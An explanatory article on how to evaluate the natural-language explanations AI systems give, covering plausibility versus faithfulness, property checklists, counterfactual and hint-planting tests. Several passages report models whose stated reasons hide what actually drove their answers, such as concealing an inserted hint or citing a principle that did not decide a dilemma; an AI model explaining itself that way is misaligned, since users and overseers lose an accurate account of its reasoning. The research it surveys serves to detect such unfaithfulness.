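# Evaluating the natural-language explanations that AI systems give

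## What is being evaluated, and why is it hard?

A natural-language explanation is a written account of why an AI system gave a particular output, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision or the solution to a physics problem. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce these explanations when asked and often when not asked. Evaluating the explanation differs from evaluating the output. A doctor can check a diagnosis against a later scan, but there is no comparable record of why the model arrived at it.

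Explanations of AI systems are older than chatbots. For years, the field of explainable AI worked with heat maps and with scores for parts of the input, mostly to help developers find faults in their own systems. It evaluated these explanations loosely. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five ran a test with users. Relying on such examples is riskier with text, because a fluent model can make almost any answer look reasonable.

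### Traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations

Users see three kinds of text that seem to explain a model's answer. One is the reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text that many models write before they answer. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) excludes raw traces from its definition of an explanation because they are not meant to communicate with a user. That exclusion is sensible, but readers still take the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer, so researchers evaluate traces as explanations too.

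Most users of the leading commercial systems never see a raw trace, though they may see a summary of it. OpenAI tells developers that its interface does not return the reasoning text, and Google offers "thought summaries" in place of Gemini's raw output. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, a different model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and the newer Claude models return no summary unless a developer asks for one. The second model may therefore leave the decisive consideration out of the summary even when the trace contains it.

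A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, and a self-explanation comes from the model that gave the answer. An explanation can be either one without being the other. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had DeepSeek R1 solve the problems and DeepSeek V3 write the post-hoc explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) randomized whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, so some of the self-explanations were not post hoc.

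These labels describe when a text appears and who wrote it, but not whether it had anything to do with the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore uses *post-hoc reasoning* in a second sense, for traces that a model writes when its answer is already fixed. In other cases the trace does affect the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted artificial snippets of reasoning into the traces of three models and found that the answers changed. They then asked the models to explain the changed answers. For the most extreme snippets, more than 90% of the replies did not disclose the influence. Because a trace can help produce an answer while the post-hoc explanation of that answer leaves this out, a verdict on one kind of text does not carry over to another.

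### A man with chest pain

Mayne and colleagues asked language models to predict, from short patient descriptions, whether a person has heart disease. A simpler, invented case shows the main distinctions. A 58-year-old man has chest pain when he climbs stairs, and his cholesterol is normal. A model answers that heart disease is likely and explains that the pain comes on with effort, which is typical of narrowed arteries.

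Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation seems reasonable to a reader, and most doctors would find this one plausible. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation gives the factors that actually determined the model's output. Suppose the man's age determined the answer. If he were 38, with the same pain and cholesterol, the model would answer "unlikely"; if he were 58 and free of pain, it would still answer "likely". The explanation would then be plausible but unfaithful.

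Now suppose the model learned from the records of a hospital where many heart patients were already taking drugs to lower their cholesterol, so normal cholesterol was associated with disease. The model answers "likely" because the man's cholesterol is normal, and its explanation gives that reason. A doctor would think the explanation absurd, but it is faithful, and it is more useful to anyone who has to repair the model than a polished paragraph about chest pain. Nauta and colleagues point out that an explanation may look wrong while truthfully reflecting a flawed model, and that a reader who only inspects the explanation cannot distinguish this case from a faulty explanation of a sound model.

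| What decided the answer | Reason in the explanation | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Age | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Chest pain | Yes | No |
| Normal cholesterol | Normal cholesterol | No | Yes |
| Age | Normal cholesterol | No | No |

The table doesn't show whether the man is actually ill, and no row would change if a scan found narrowed arteries or healthy ones. If he is ill, the model that relied on his normal cholesterol was right by luck, but its explanation was still faithful.

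In practice, models sometimes give right answers with unfaithful explanations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it.

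Mayne and colleagues found a less innocent case in a moral dilemma, where there is no answer key. A car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve, so the principle it had cited, though respectable, did not determine its choice.

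Good writing causes part of the gap between the two properties. Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, considers a statistical model that estimates a smoker's six-year risk of lung cancer at 6%. The most accurate account of the model lists all the inputs behind that figure: age, sex, race, schooling, family history, and smoking a pack a day for 50 years. People understand a short causal story far more easily, so a good writer would keep the smoking, contrast it with the lack of lung cancer in the family, and drop the rest, which makes the explanation less true to the model.

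Later researchers usually trace the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often measure plausibility and report it as faithfulness. Their example is a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the attached explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

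### Why nobody can look up the real reasons

In principle, a model's reasons can be found, because a developer can record every number the model computes before it outputs "likely". Turning those billions of numbers into reasons is hard, and it is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), lists the remaining obstacles. An analysis may identify one path that really contributes to an answer and miss others that also contribute. Most methods for tracing such paths explain a single token (a word or piece of a word), but a reasoned diagnosis runs to hundreds of tokens. Some computations may have no faithful description in human language at all. The work is also slow. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand what its tools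 had found for a prompt of only tens of words, and the tools captured only a fraction of the computation. The survey describes the incompleteness and the human effort required as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. For now, though, evaluators have no list of true reasons to check an explanation against, and outsiders often can't access the internal numbers at all.

Human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. A cardiologist can say why she would suspect heart disease, but if the model's explanation matches hers, that shows only that it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge its explanation, they would not need one. They also reject comparison with reference explanations written by people, because these describe what the model should have considered.

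Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions would improve even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works.

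Every test of faithfulness is therefore indirect. The evaluator works out what the explanation implies about the model's behaviour and checks whether the model behaves that way. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many such tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Barez and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption. Two models with identical behaviour may compute their answers quite differently, one from robust features of the input and the other from a brittle shortcut. A behavioural test can therefore show that an explanation is false more easily than it can show that one is true.

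Showing that an explanation is unfaithful, on the other hand, is easy. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

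### Changed inputs and control groups

In the most common indirect test, the evaluator gives the model a changed version of an input, called a counterfactual input, to see whether the output changes too. For example, the evaluator might change the 58-year-old's age to 38. Mayne and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with two patients who differ only in age. If the model gives different answers for them, age made a difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

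Changing one fact at a time can miss how the model uses facts in combination. Age, for example, might matter only when the patient also has chest pain. Careless edits can also produce patients who could not exist, and the model's answer about an impossible patient is weak evidence of how it answers about real ones. Models are also somewhat random, so a single changed answer may be noise.

Researchers can also use counterfactual inputs to measure what a reader learns from an explanation. Simulatability is how well an observer, called the predictor, can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. The predictor may be a person or another language model. Suppose one predictor reads the explanation about chest pain and correctly predicts the model's answers for 80 of 100 similar patients. If a second predictor, who has seen the model's original answer but not the explanation, gets 79 right, then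 most of the first predictor's success came from the patient descriptions and common sense.

Evaluations therefore need a no-explanation control group or an equivalent comparison. Mayne and colleagues had the same predictor make its forecast twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Palod and colleagues divided their participants into five groups of 25, one of which saw only the question and the model's answer.

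Studies of decisions also need this comparison. They usually measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. If a doctor accepts a mistaken answer of "likely", only a comparison with doctors who saw the answer without the explanation can show whether the explanation caused the mistake.

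### Three settings for an evaluation

A computer program, a paid volunteer or an expert such as a cardiologist can evaluate the same explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies evaluations by which kind of evaluator they use, and most later work follows its scheme.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses an automatic measure as a proxy for explanation quality, without human participants. For example, a program might change whichever fact the explanation mentions and count how often the system's answer changes from "likely" to "unlikely". This is cheap and works on thousands of cases, but it shows only what the measure captures, and Doshi-Velez and Kim would prefer that researchers first validate the measure with people.

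In human-grounded evaluation, participants, usually laypeople, carry out a simplified task. They might read the explanation for the man with chest pain and predict the model's answer for the next patient. The researcher learns whether people in general can follow and use the explanation. Participants have to be recruited and paid, though much less than specialists.

Application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do the real task, such as cardiologists diagnosing patients. It takes the most money, planning and specialists' time, and gives the strongest evidence that an explanation serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanation's benefit against a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human colleague would have helped. Experiments are needed to determine whether findings from the cheaper settings hold in this one.

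Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 scheme made no provision for model judges, which have appeared since. A model judge is a language model that rates explanations or takes the place of a human participant, as the predictors used by Mayne and colleagues do. A study that uses model judges instead of people may copy a human experiment down to the wording of the questions, but by Doshi-Velez and Kim's definitions it is still functionally grounded, because no human takes part.

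## Which properties should be measured?

A faithful explanation can still be useless, for example if it is too long to read or doesn't help a doctor decide what to do next. Nauta and colleagues therefore divide explanation quality into separate properties. An evaluator scores each one and can show the scores side by side, for instance on a radar chart.

### From twelve properties to fifteen

Nauta and colleagues drew twelve properties from earlier writing on what makes an explanation good, merging different names for the same idea. They call the set the Co-12 because every name begins with "co". Six concern the content of an explanation: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity, which is how hard the explanation's concepts are to grasp. Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation. The last three, context, coherence and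 controllability, concern the user. They use "correctness" to mean faithfulness and "coherence" to mean plausibility.

Correctness and completeness are easy to confuse. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, compare them to precision and recall, two standard measures of a model's performance. Suppose the model relied on the man's age, chest pain and cholesterol, but its explanation mentions his chest pain and a family history of heart disease. Correctness is one half, because one of the two stated reasons is real, and completeness is one third, because the explanation includes only one of the three real reasons. If it mentioned only the chest pain, it would be fully correct but still one third complete. Evaluators can't usually calculate these scores, because they rarely know the model's real reasons.

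The Co-12 apply to explanations of every kind, and only 12% of the papers Nauta and colleagues categorized used text to explain a model. Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted the list to explanations that a language model writes when prompted. They borrowed from *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), in which Liao, Zhang and colleagues compiled their own twelve criteria and asked people how much each mattered.

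Nejadgholi and colleagues renamed covariate complexity "comprehensibility", a more natural name when the explanation is in words. They split context into personalization and actionability, because a language model can adapt its text to the reader and the situation. They also added translucence, whether an explanation states its own limits, and novelty, whether it gives users information they did not already have. Language models can often provide new information because they learn a great deal in training.

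| Group | Property | The explanation... | In the Co-12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | reflects how the model reached its output | Yes |
| Content | Completeness | covers all the factors that contributed | Yes |
| Content | Consistency | is the same for the same input | Yes |
| Content | Continuity | changes little when the input changes little | Yes |
| Content | Contrastivity | shows why this output and not another | Yes |
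| Content | Comprehensibility | uses concepts that people understand | As covariate complexity |
| Presentation | Compactness | is short and does not repeat itself | Yes |
| Presentation | Composition | has a clear structure | Yes |
| Presentation | Confidence | conveys how certain the model is | Yes |
| Presentation | Translucence | admits its limits or mentions alternatives | No |
| User | Actionability | helps the user decide what to do next | As part of context |
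| User | Personalization | suits the user's needs and situation | As part of context |
| User | Coherence | fits what the user knows and expects | Yes |
| User | Controllability | allows the user to question or refine it | Yes |
| User | Novelty | gives the user new or non-obvious information | No |

Nejadgholi and colleagues rename covariate complexity "comprehensibility" and define it by the concepts in the text. Liao and colleagues, from whom they took the word, call an explanation comprehensible if it is easy to understand, which depends on the reader. Two evaluators could therefore both report comprehensibility and mean different things.

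A larger gap is that no property in the table covers factual truth. If a model relied on a false medical claim, an explanation that repeats the claim is correct by the table's definition. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, treat the truth of the content as a separate property. They expect it may matter more now that generative AI produces explanations.

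### Scoring the chest-pain explanation

In the example of the 58-year-old man, the model's stated reason for answering "likely" was that his pain comes on with effort. To score the content of this explanation, an evaluator mostly has to run the model again. The explanation is correct if the pain led to the answer. If it did, deleting the pain from the description should change the answer or make the model less sure. The explanation is complete if nothing else mattered much. The evaluator can check this by giving the model only the pain and seeing whether it still answers "likely".

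To test consistency, the evaluator might submit the same description 20 times and count how often the model gives the pain as its reason. Comparing the exact words would be too strict, because language models seldom word an answer the same way twice. To test continuity, the evaluator changes the man's age to 57. If the answer stays the same, the reason should too. The explanation is contrastive if it shows why the answer was not "unlikely", and it fails if the model gives the same explanation for patients it classifies as healthy. The explanation is comprehensible, since most people know what pain on climbing stairs is. The evaluator could confirm this by asking a few readers to restate the reason in their own words.

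The presentation scores are mixed. The explanation is compact because it gives one reason in one sentence, and a program can measure this by counting words and reasons. Its composition is good if readers pick out the reason quickly, which the evaluator can time. But it fails on confidence, because "likely" could mean 55% or 95%. It would pass if it gave a probability that matched later diagnoses, so that about 80 of every 100 patients given a figure of 80% turned out to be ill. It also fails on translucence, because it doesn't mention that the model saw only a few facts about the man and no recording of his heart. To test translucence, an evaluator would look for cases where the explanation doesn't hold and check whether the text warns of them.

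Measuring the user properties requires actual readers. The explanation is actionable if doctors who have read it choose a suitable next test more often than doctors who haven't. Nauta and colleagues also describe an automatic measure for explanations that suggest a change, which scores each suggestion by its difficulty. Telling the man that he would be at low risk if he were 38 gets an infinite score, because he can't get younger.

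Most doctors would find the explanation coherent, and their ratings would measure this. Novelty depends on the reader. A cardiologist already knows that this kind of pain suggests a problem with the arteries, but the patient may not. Both can report whether they learned anything, and they can rate how well the text suits them to measure personalization. To test controllability, the doctor asks about the cholesterol, and the evaluator scores the explanation before and after the question. Since different people can score the same sentence so differently, a score for a user property means little unless the evaluator describes the users.

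### Where the properties conflict

Nauta and colleagues doubt that any explanation method can do well on all twelve of their properties. Completeness and compactness are close to opposites, as Reiter's smoker example showed.

Coherence can also conflict with correctness, as it did in the accurate explanation that the model relied on the man's normal cholesterol. Averaging the two scores would hide the most useful finding, that the model is flawed. Evaluators should report the scores separately and investigate when they differ.

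Liao and colleagues point out other conflicts between properties. If a model's decisions are erratic, a faithful explanation has to be erratic too, so it will score badly on continuity. An explanation that agrees with everything the user believes can't be very novel.

It is much less clear how steep these trade-offs are. In 2023, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues knew of only one study that had found conflicts between properties in its data, and its explanations did not come from explainable-AI methods. Most papers simply asserted that trade-offs existed. Nejadgholi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Swaroop and colleagues on decisions under time pressure. Simpler explanations sped up decisions but increased the risk of overreliance, while more detailed ones improved understanding but slowed people down.

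Nauta and colleagues take from Herman a two-step way to handle the conflict. The developer first makes the explanation as correct and complete as possible, then simplifies it for the reader, and so knows what the simplification removed. This is harder with language models, because the model usually writes the short version directly and there is no full version to compare it with.

### What evaluators measure in practice

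Few researchers measure more than two of these properties. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues examined, 181 measured at least one property quantitatively, and 129 of those measured only one or two. Coherence was among the most commonly measured, so many of these researchers were measuring plausibility. User studies appeared in 22% of the 312 papers, and fewer than a quarter of those papers, about one in 20 overall, involved domain experts.

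In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure: of 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, they identified 128 (0.7%) that included a human study. Their sample was much broader than that of Nauta and colleagues, who read papers that introduced a new method at twelve leading conferences. Suh and colleagues also identified user studies by searching for certain terms, which would miss studies that use other words. For papers that propose a method, 22% is therefore the better guide, although that count ends in 2020.

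Automatic measures still dominate the field, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). *EXCODER* (2026), which concerns models that classify time series, is typical. It uses the Co-12 and measures correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence without users. Although coherence concerns people's beliefs, *EXCODER* measures it by whether different explanation methods agree with one another.

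Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* that a preliminary count found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented the count at a seminar in 2025. The number of distinct properties is smaller, because some are the same property under different names and others overlap. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of the measures used in evaluation, sorts those measures into 41 kinds and notes a lack of consensus about when and how to use them.

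Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues reviewed 82 healthcare studies in which users, mostly with medical training, evaluated explanations from real AI systems. Researchers measured understanding in 33 of the studies and trust in about 30, but completeness in only three and correctness in one. In 17 studies, they measured understanding only by asking users how well they understood. Samples were often very small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies. Only ten of the 82 studies used explanations purely in text, so the findings may not fully apply to language models.

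The reviewers also recorded 85 relations between properties. They counted a relation when a quantitative study found a significant correlation, or when a qualitative study reported that one property affected another. Most of the relations connect users' perceptions of a system with their experience of it. For instance, one study compared a narrative explanation with bullet points and found that the structure affected mental effort, confidence and trust.

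Information expectedness is how far the user anticipated the content of the explanation, and is close to coherence in the Co-12. It was related to about ten other properties, including trust, confidence and usefulness. Clinicians therefore seem to trust explanations that match their expectations, but researchers almost never measured correctness, so the studies cannot show whether the explanations deserved that trust.

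### Ends in themselves, or proxies?

The list of fifteen properties is based on expert consensus. Nejadgholi and colleagues revised it in a series of reviews with a researcher in explainable AI, several model developers, a technical manager and a decision-maker from an organization. They illustrated their approach with an example but left its validation to future experiments. Nobody yet knows whether two evaluators using the list would give the same explanation similar scores, or whether an explanation with high scores helps anyone.

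In surveys by Liao and colleagues, 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 online workers who owned financial assets rated the importance of twelve criteria for various imagined tasks. Faithfulness ranked first overall, translucence second and novelty last. This is indirect evidence, and it supports adding translucence to the Co-12 more than it supports adding novelty.

The ratings also changed with the task. Completeness ranked third for auditing a model but tenth for supporting a decision. Comprehensibility ranked first for finding out what a system can do and seventh for auditing. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between fields of application such as medicine, hiring and lending. These are small surveys of opinion, however, and people may not know what influences them. The participants ranked coherence near the bottom, yet in the healthcare studies, explanations that matched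 expectations were associated with trust and confidence.

If priorities depend on the task, it makes sense to start there. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) argues that properties such as faithfulness are proxies, only weakly related to what people use explanations for. It proposes instead to specify the decision an explanation should support, and to value the explanation by how much it improves that decision.

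Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and not ordering one scores a fixed amount in between, such as 0.5. If 40 of 100 patients are ill, a doctor who knows only that proportion does best by ordering no biopsies, and averages 0.5. A doctor who could tell exactly who was ill would order 40 biopsies and average 0.7. The most that any explanation could add to the first doctor's score is therefore 0.2. Using real hospital records, they estimated that the best possible use of the patient information would add about 0.12.

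The next step is to find out how much of that gain people already achieve without the explanation. If they already use most of the information, even a perfect explanation can't help much. An experiment that compares people's decisions with and without the explanation is worth running only after this check.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model increased accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words increased it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so most of the benefit may not have depended on the explanations' correctness. In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and no type of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 points. The calculation would have predicted this, because the explanations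 gave people little useful information that they had not already extracted from the reviews.

This is a strong case against treating a high correctness score as proof that an explanation is useful. But measuring decisions requires a right answer to score them against, and sometimes there isn't one. Stumpf and colleagues give the example of loans, where a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

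Other users want to know about the model itself. An auditor, for example, may need to find out whether a system uses applicants' age. Random highlights would mislead her, even if they improved other people's decisions, because her purpose is to get a correct account of the system. Stumpf and colleagues therefore recommend that audits measure faithfulness, stability and the auditor's actual understanding. They consider the joint performance of people and AI irrelevant in audits.

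Nejadgholi and colleagues argue that explanations must be faithful whatever the audience, whereas Guo and colleagues argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for human understanding. Which view applies depends on how the explanation is presented. If it is presented only as an aid to a decision, it is fair to test whether it improves decisions. But most natural-language explanations are presented as the model's reasons, and users will act on them as such, so almost any evaluation should measure correctness. The other properties are optional. A hospital that wants to help its doctors diagnose heart disease should measure confidence and actionability, while one that suspects its system relies too heavily on age should measure completeness and can tolerate a long explanation.

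The healthcare reviewers suggest a procedure for choosing which properties to measure. Evaluators first list the properties that matter for their users, task and purpose, and look for existing measures of each. They then set aside the properties they can measure without asking users, and rank the rest by importance. They work down this ranking as far as the users' time allows. If doctors can spare only five minutes, for example, a questionnaire with 20 questions is too long.

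## How can one test whether an explanation gives the model's real reasons?

Most tests of faithfulness start from a counterfactual input, such as the same patient at a different age. They differ in what the evaluator changes and what counts as a failure, and these differences greatly affect the results.

### Inserting a word

The simplest test adds a word to the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, tried it on small language models, some of which judged whether one sentence follows from another. One model received a sentence about a man in a black suit playing an instrument, followed by "A tall person in a suit." It answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit",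 the model switched to "contradiction" and explained: "A man is not a tall person." This explanation failed the test because it did not mention "blue".

For each item, Atanasova and colleagues tried up to 32 insertions. Half were random adjectives or adverbs, and the rest came from a second model trained to find insertions that change the answer. They tested four model setups on three datasets. In the worst setup for each dataset, they found an insertion that changed the answer but was not mentioned in the explanation for 37%, 52% and 59% of the items. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. A longer search would find more failures, and if no insertion changed the answer, the item counted in the model's favour even though the explanation was never tested.

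Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, repeated the test on four newer open models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They counted only the cases where the inserted word changed the answer, and in 55% of those the explanation omitted the word. The most comparable figures from 2023, for random insertions, range from 54% to 84%. This may be progress, though the datasets and the inserted words differ.

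Wang and Atanasova then gave each model a list of the five input words that had most influenced its answer and asked it to rewrite its explanation. After three rounds, the failure rate had fallen to 36%. Some of this improvement may be an artefact, because explanations do better on the test if they contain particular words, and the models had been given those words in the feedback.

An explanation can also fail the test and still be accurate. Adding "blue" might have made the model give more weight to "tall", in which case "A man is not a tall person" would accurately explain its answer. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, but did not check. They argue that the explanation should still mention the inserted word, because adding it changed the answer.

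### Explanations that list everything

The word-insertion test measures completeness. It penalizes an explanation for leaving out a factor that mattered, but not for adding factors that didn't. A model could therefore pass every time by repeating the whole input, for example, by saying that it considered the man's age, sex, chest pain, cholesterol and blood pressure. That explanation would not help a doctor who wants to know which of these facts decided the answer.

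Siegel, Camburu and colleagues close this loophole in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024). Their Correlational Counterfactual Test also includes insertions that make little difference, and measures whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They measure a word's influence by how much it changes the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A word that lowers the probability of the answer "likely" from 90% to 60% counts as influential even though the model's answer stays the same.

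Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, introduced a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which needs only the answers, not these probabilities. Suppose an evaluator inserts 100 words, one at a time, and 20 of them change the answer. The table compares three invented models.

| What the model's explanations mention | Of the 20 influential words | Of the 80 others | Pass rate, word insertion | Correlation |
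|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word | 20 | 80 | 100% | None |
| Mostly the words that mattered | 15 | 10 | 75% | 0.58 |
| A random quarter of the words | 5 | 20 | 25% | 0 |

The correlation is (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)), where *a* and *b* count the influential words that the explanations mention and omit, and *c* and *d* count the same for the other words. For the selective model this gives (15 × 70 − 5 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 25 × 75), or 0.58. The model that mentions everything gets no credit, because its mentions never vary and so cannot correlate with influence.

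This score depends on how many of the inserted words change the answer. If only 5 in 100 did, and the selective model mentioned words at the same two rates as before, its correlation would fall to 0.38 although its explanations were no worse. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose F-AUROC, a measure that such imbalances do not affect. It compares the share of influential words that the explanations mention with the share of unimportant words, at several levels of detail. A model scores well if its brief explanations mention the influential words and only its longer ones add the unimportant words.

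Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more capable models gave more faithful explanations by every measure they considered. However, as *The Probabilities Also Matter* acknowledges, tests that match words do not penalize an illogical explanation that mentions the right words. For example, "Heart disease is likely because the man is not 58" would pass. The 2024 experiments also inserted only single adjectives and adverbs, and did not count synonyms as mentions.

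Matton and colleagues (2025) apply the same comparison to whole concepts, such as a patient's age, which matter more to doctors than stray adjectives. Suppose that changing patients' ages moves the model's probability of "likely" by 40 percentage points on average, while changing the type of pain moves it by 10 and changing the cholesterol by 2. Faithful explanations should mention age most often. If nine in ten mention the pain and only two in ten mention age, the explanations systematically understate the role of age. An evaluator could not have learned this from any single case. However, the edits can create impossible patients, as Mayne and colleagues found when they applied the method to breast-cancer records.

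An explanation can mention the most influential facts and still give too little to produce the answer. To test for this, Atanasova and colleagues built new inputs out of the explanations. In one example, a model had to decide whether people talking outside a building were having a chat before going into work. It answered "neutral", explaining that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers gave it only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it instead answered that the second sentence follows from the first.

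On a dataset of commonsense questions, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed this check, depending on the model setup. The check works only where a program can turn an explanation back into an input. For the pairs of sentences, the researchers relied on explanations that followed set templates, such as "X is the same as Y", and could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs. They could not apply the check to their third dataset.

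### Tracing both texts back to the input

Matching words is a crude way to decide what an explanation depends on. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) instead compare the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, is named after Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the things that contributed to it. A program hides some of the input words, records the probability of the model's answer, and repeats this with other words hidden. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution across these combinations.

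Suppose the description of the man with chest pain contained only two facts, his pain and his age. The model gives "likely" a probability of 30% when both are hidden, 40% when only the pain is visible, 70% when only the age is visible, and 90% when both are visible. The pain adds 10 percentage points when the age is hidden and 20 when it is visible, so its value is the average, 15. The age adds 40 points when the pain is hidden and 50 when it is visible, so its value is 45, and it gets three quarters of the credit for the answer.

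The program then does the same for each word of the explanation. If the pain gets 80% of the credit for the explanation and age gets 20%, the two profiles don't match and CC-SHAP is low. Each extra word in the input doubles the number of combinations, so in practice the program tries only a random sample of them.

CC-SHAP gives a degree of agreement instead of a yes-or-no result, and nobody has to decide whether an explanation "mentions" something. But it is slow and needs the model's word probabilities. It also doesn't assess what the explanation claims. An explanation that says the man's age protects him could depend on the number 58 as much as one that says his age endangers him.

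### Planting a hint

In the tests so far, the evaluator has to find out which parts of an ordinary input affect the answer. The evaluator can instead control the cause by planting a hint in the input. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test, which examines reasoning traces. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate it with a question about 3!, which is 1 × 2 × 3. The evaluator asks whether 3! equals (A) 3 or (B) 6 and adds that the suggested answer is A. A model that chose B without the suggestion now writes that 3! = 3 and chooses A. The suggestion changed the answer, but the trace gives arithmetic as the reason.

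Turpin and colleagues also used subtler hints, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always A. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognize such a pattern, in which case nobody should expect the model to mention it. An explicit suggestion avoids most of this problem.

Recent results depend heavily on which text the evaluator reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and compares how often they mention a hint in the trace with how often they mention it in the answer that follows.

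| Model | Mentions the hint in its trace | Mentions the hint in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the model's answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its trace in 55% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 12%. If mentions in the trace and the answer were independent, about 4% of cases would have a mention only in the answer, so the omissions are not just random variation in what the model repeats.

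Both papers detected mentions by searching for keywords. This method counts traces that mention a hint to reject it, so the figures for traces are probably too high. The figures for answers matter more to ordinary users, who often see only the answer, and in three of the five models the answers almost never mention the hint.

Anthropic came to doubt that hint tests were still useful. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the report a developer publishes with a new model), the company wrote that the model used hints much less than its predecessors, and in some settings "essentially not at all". In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, it wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues argue more generally that tests that depend on a model being easily misled or reasoning badly become less informative as models improve.

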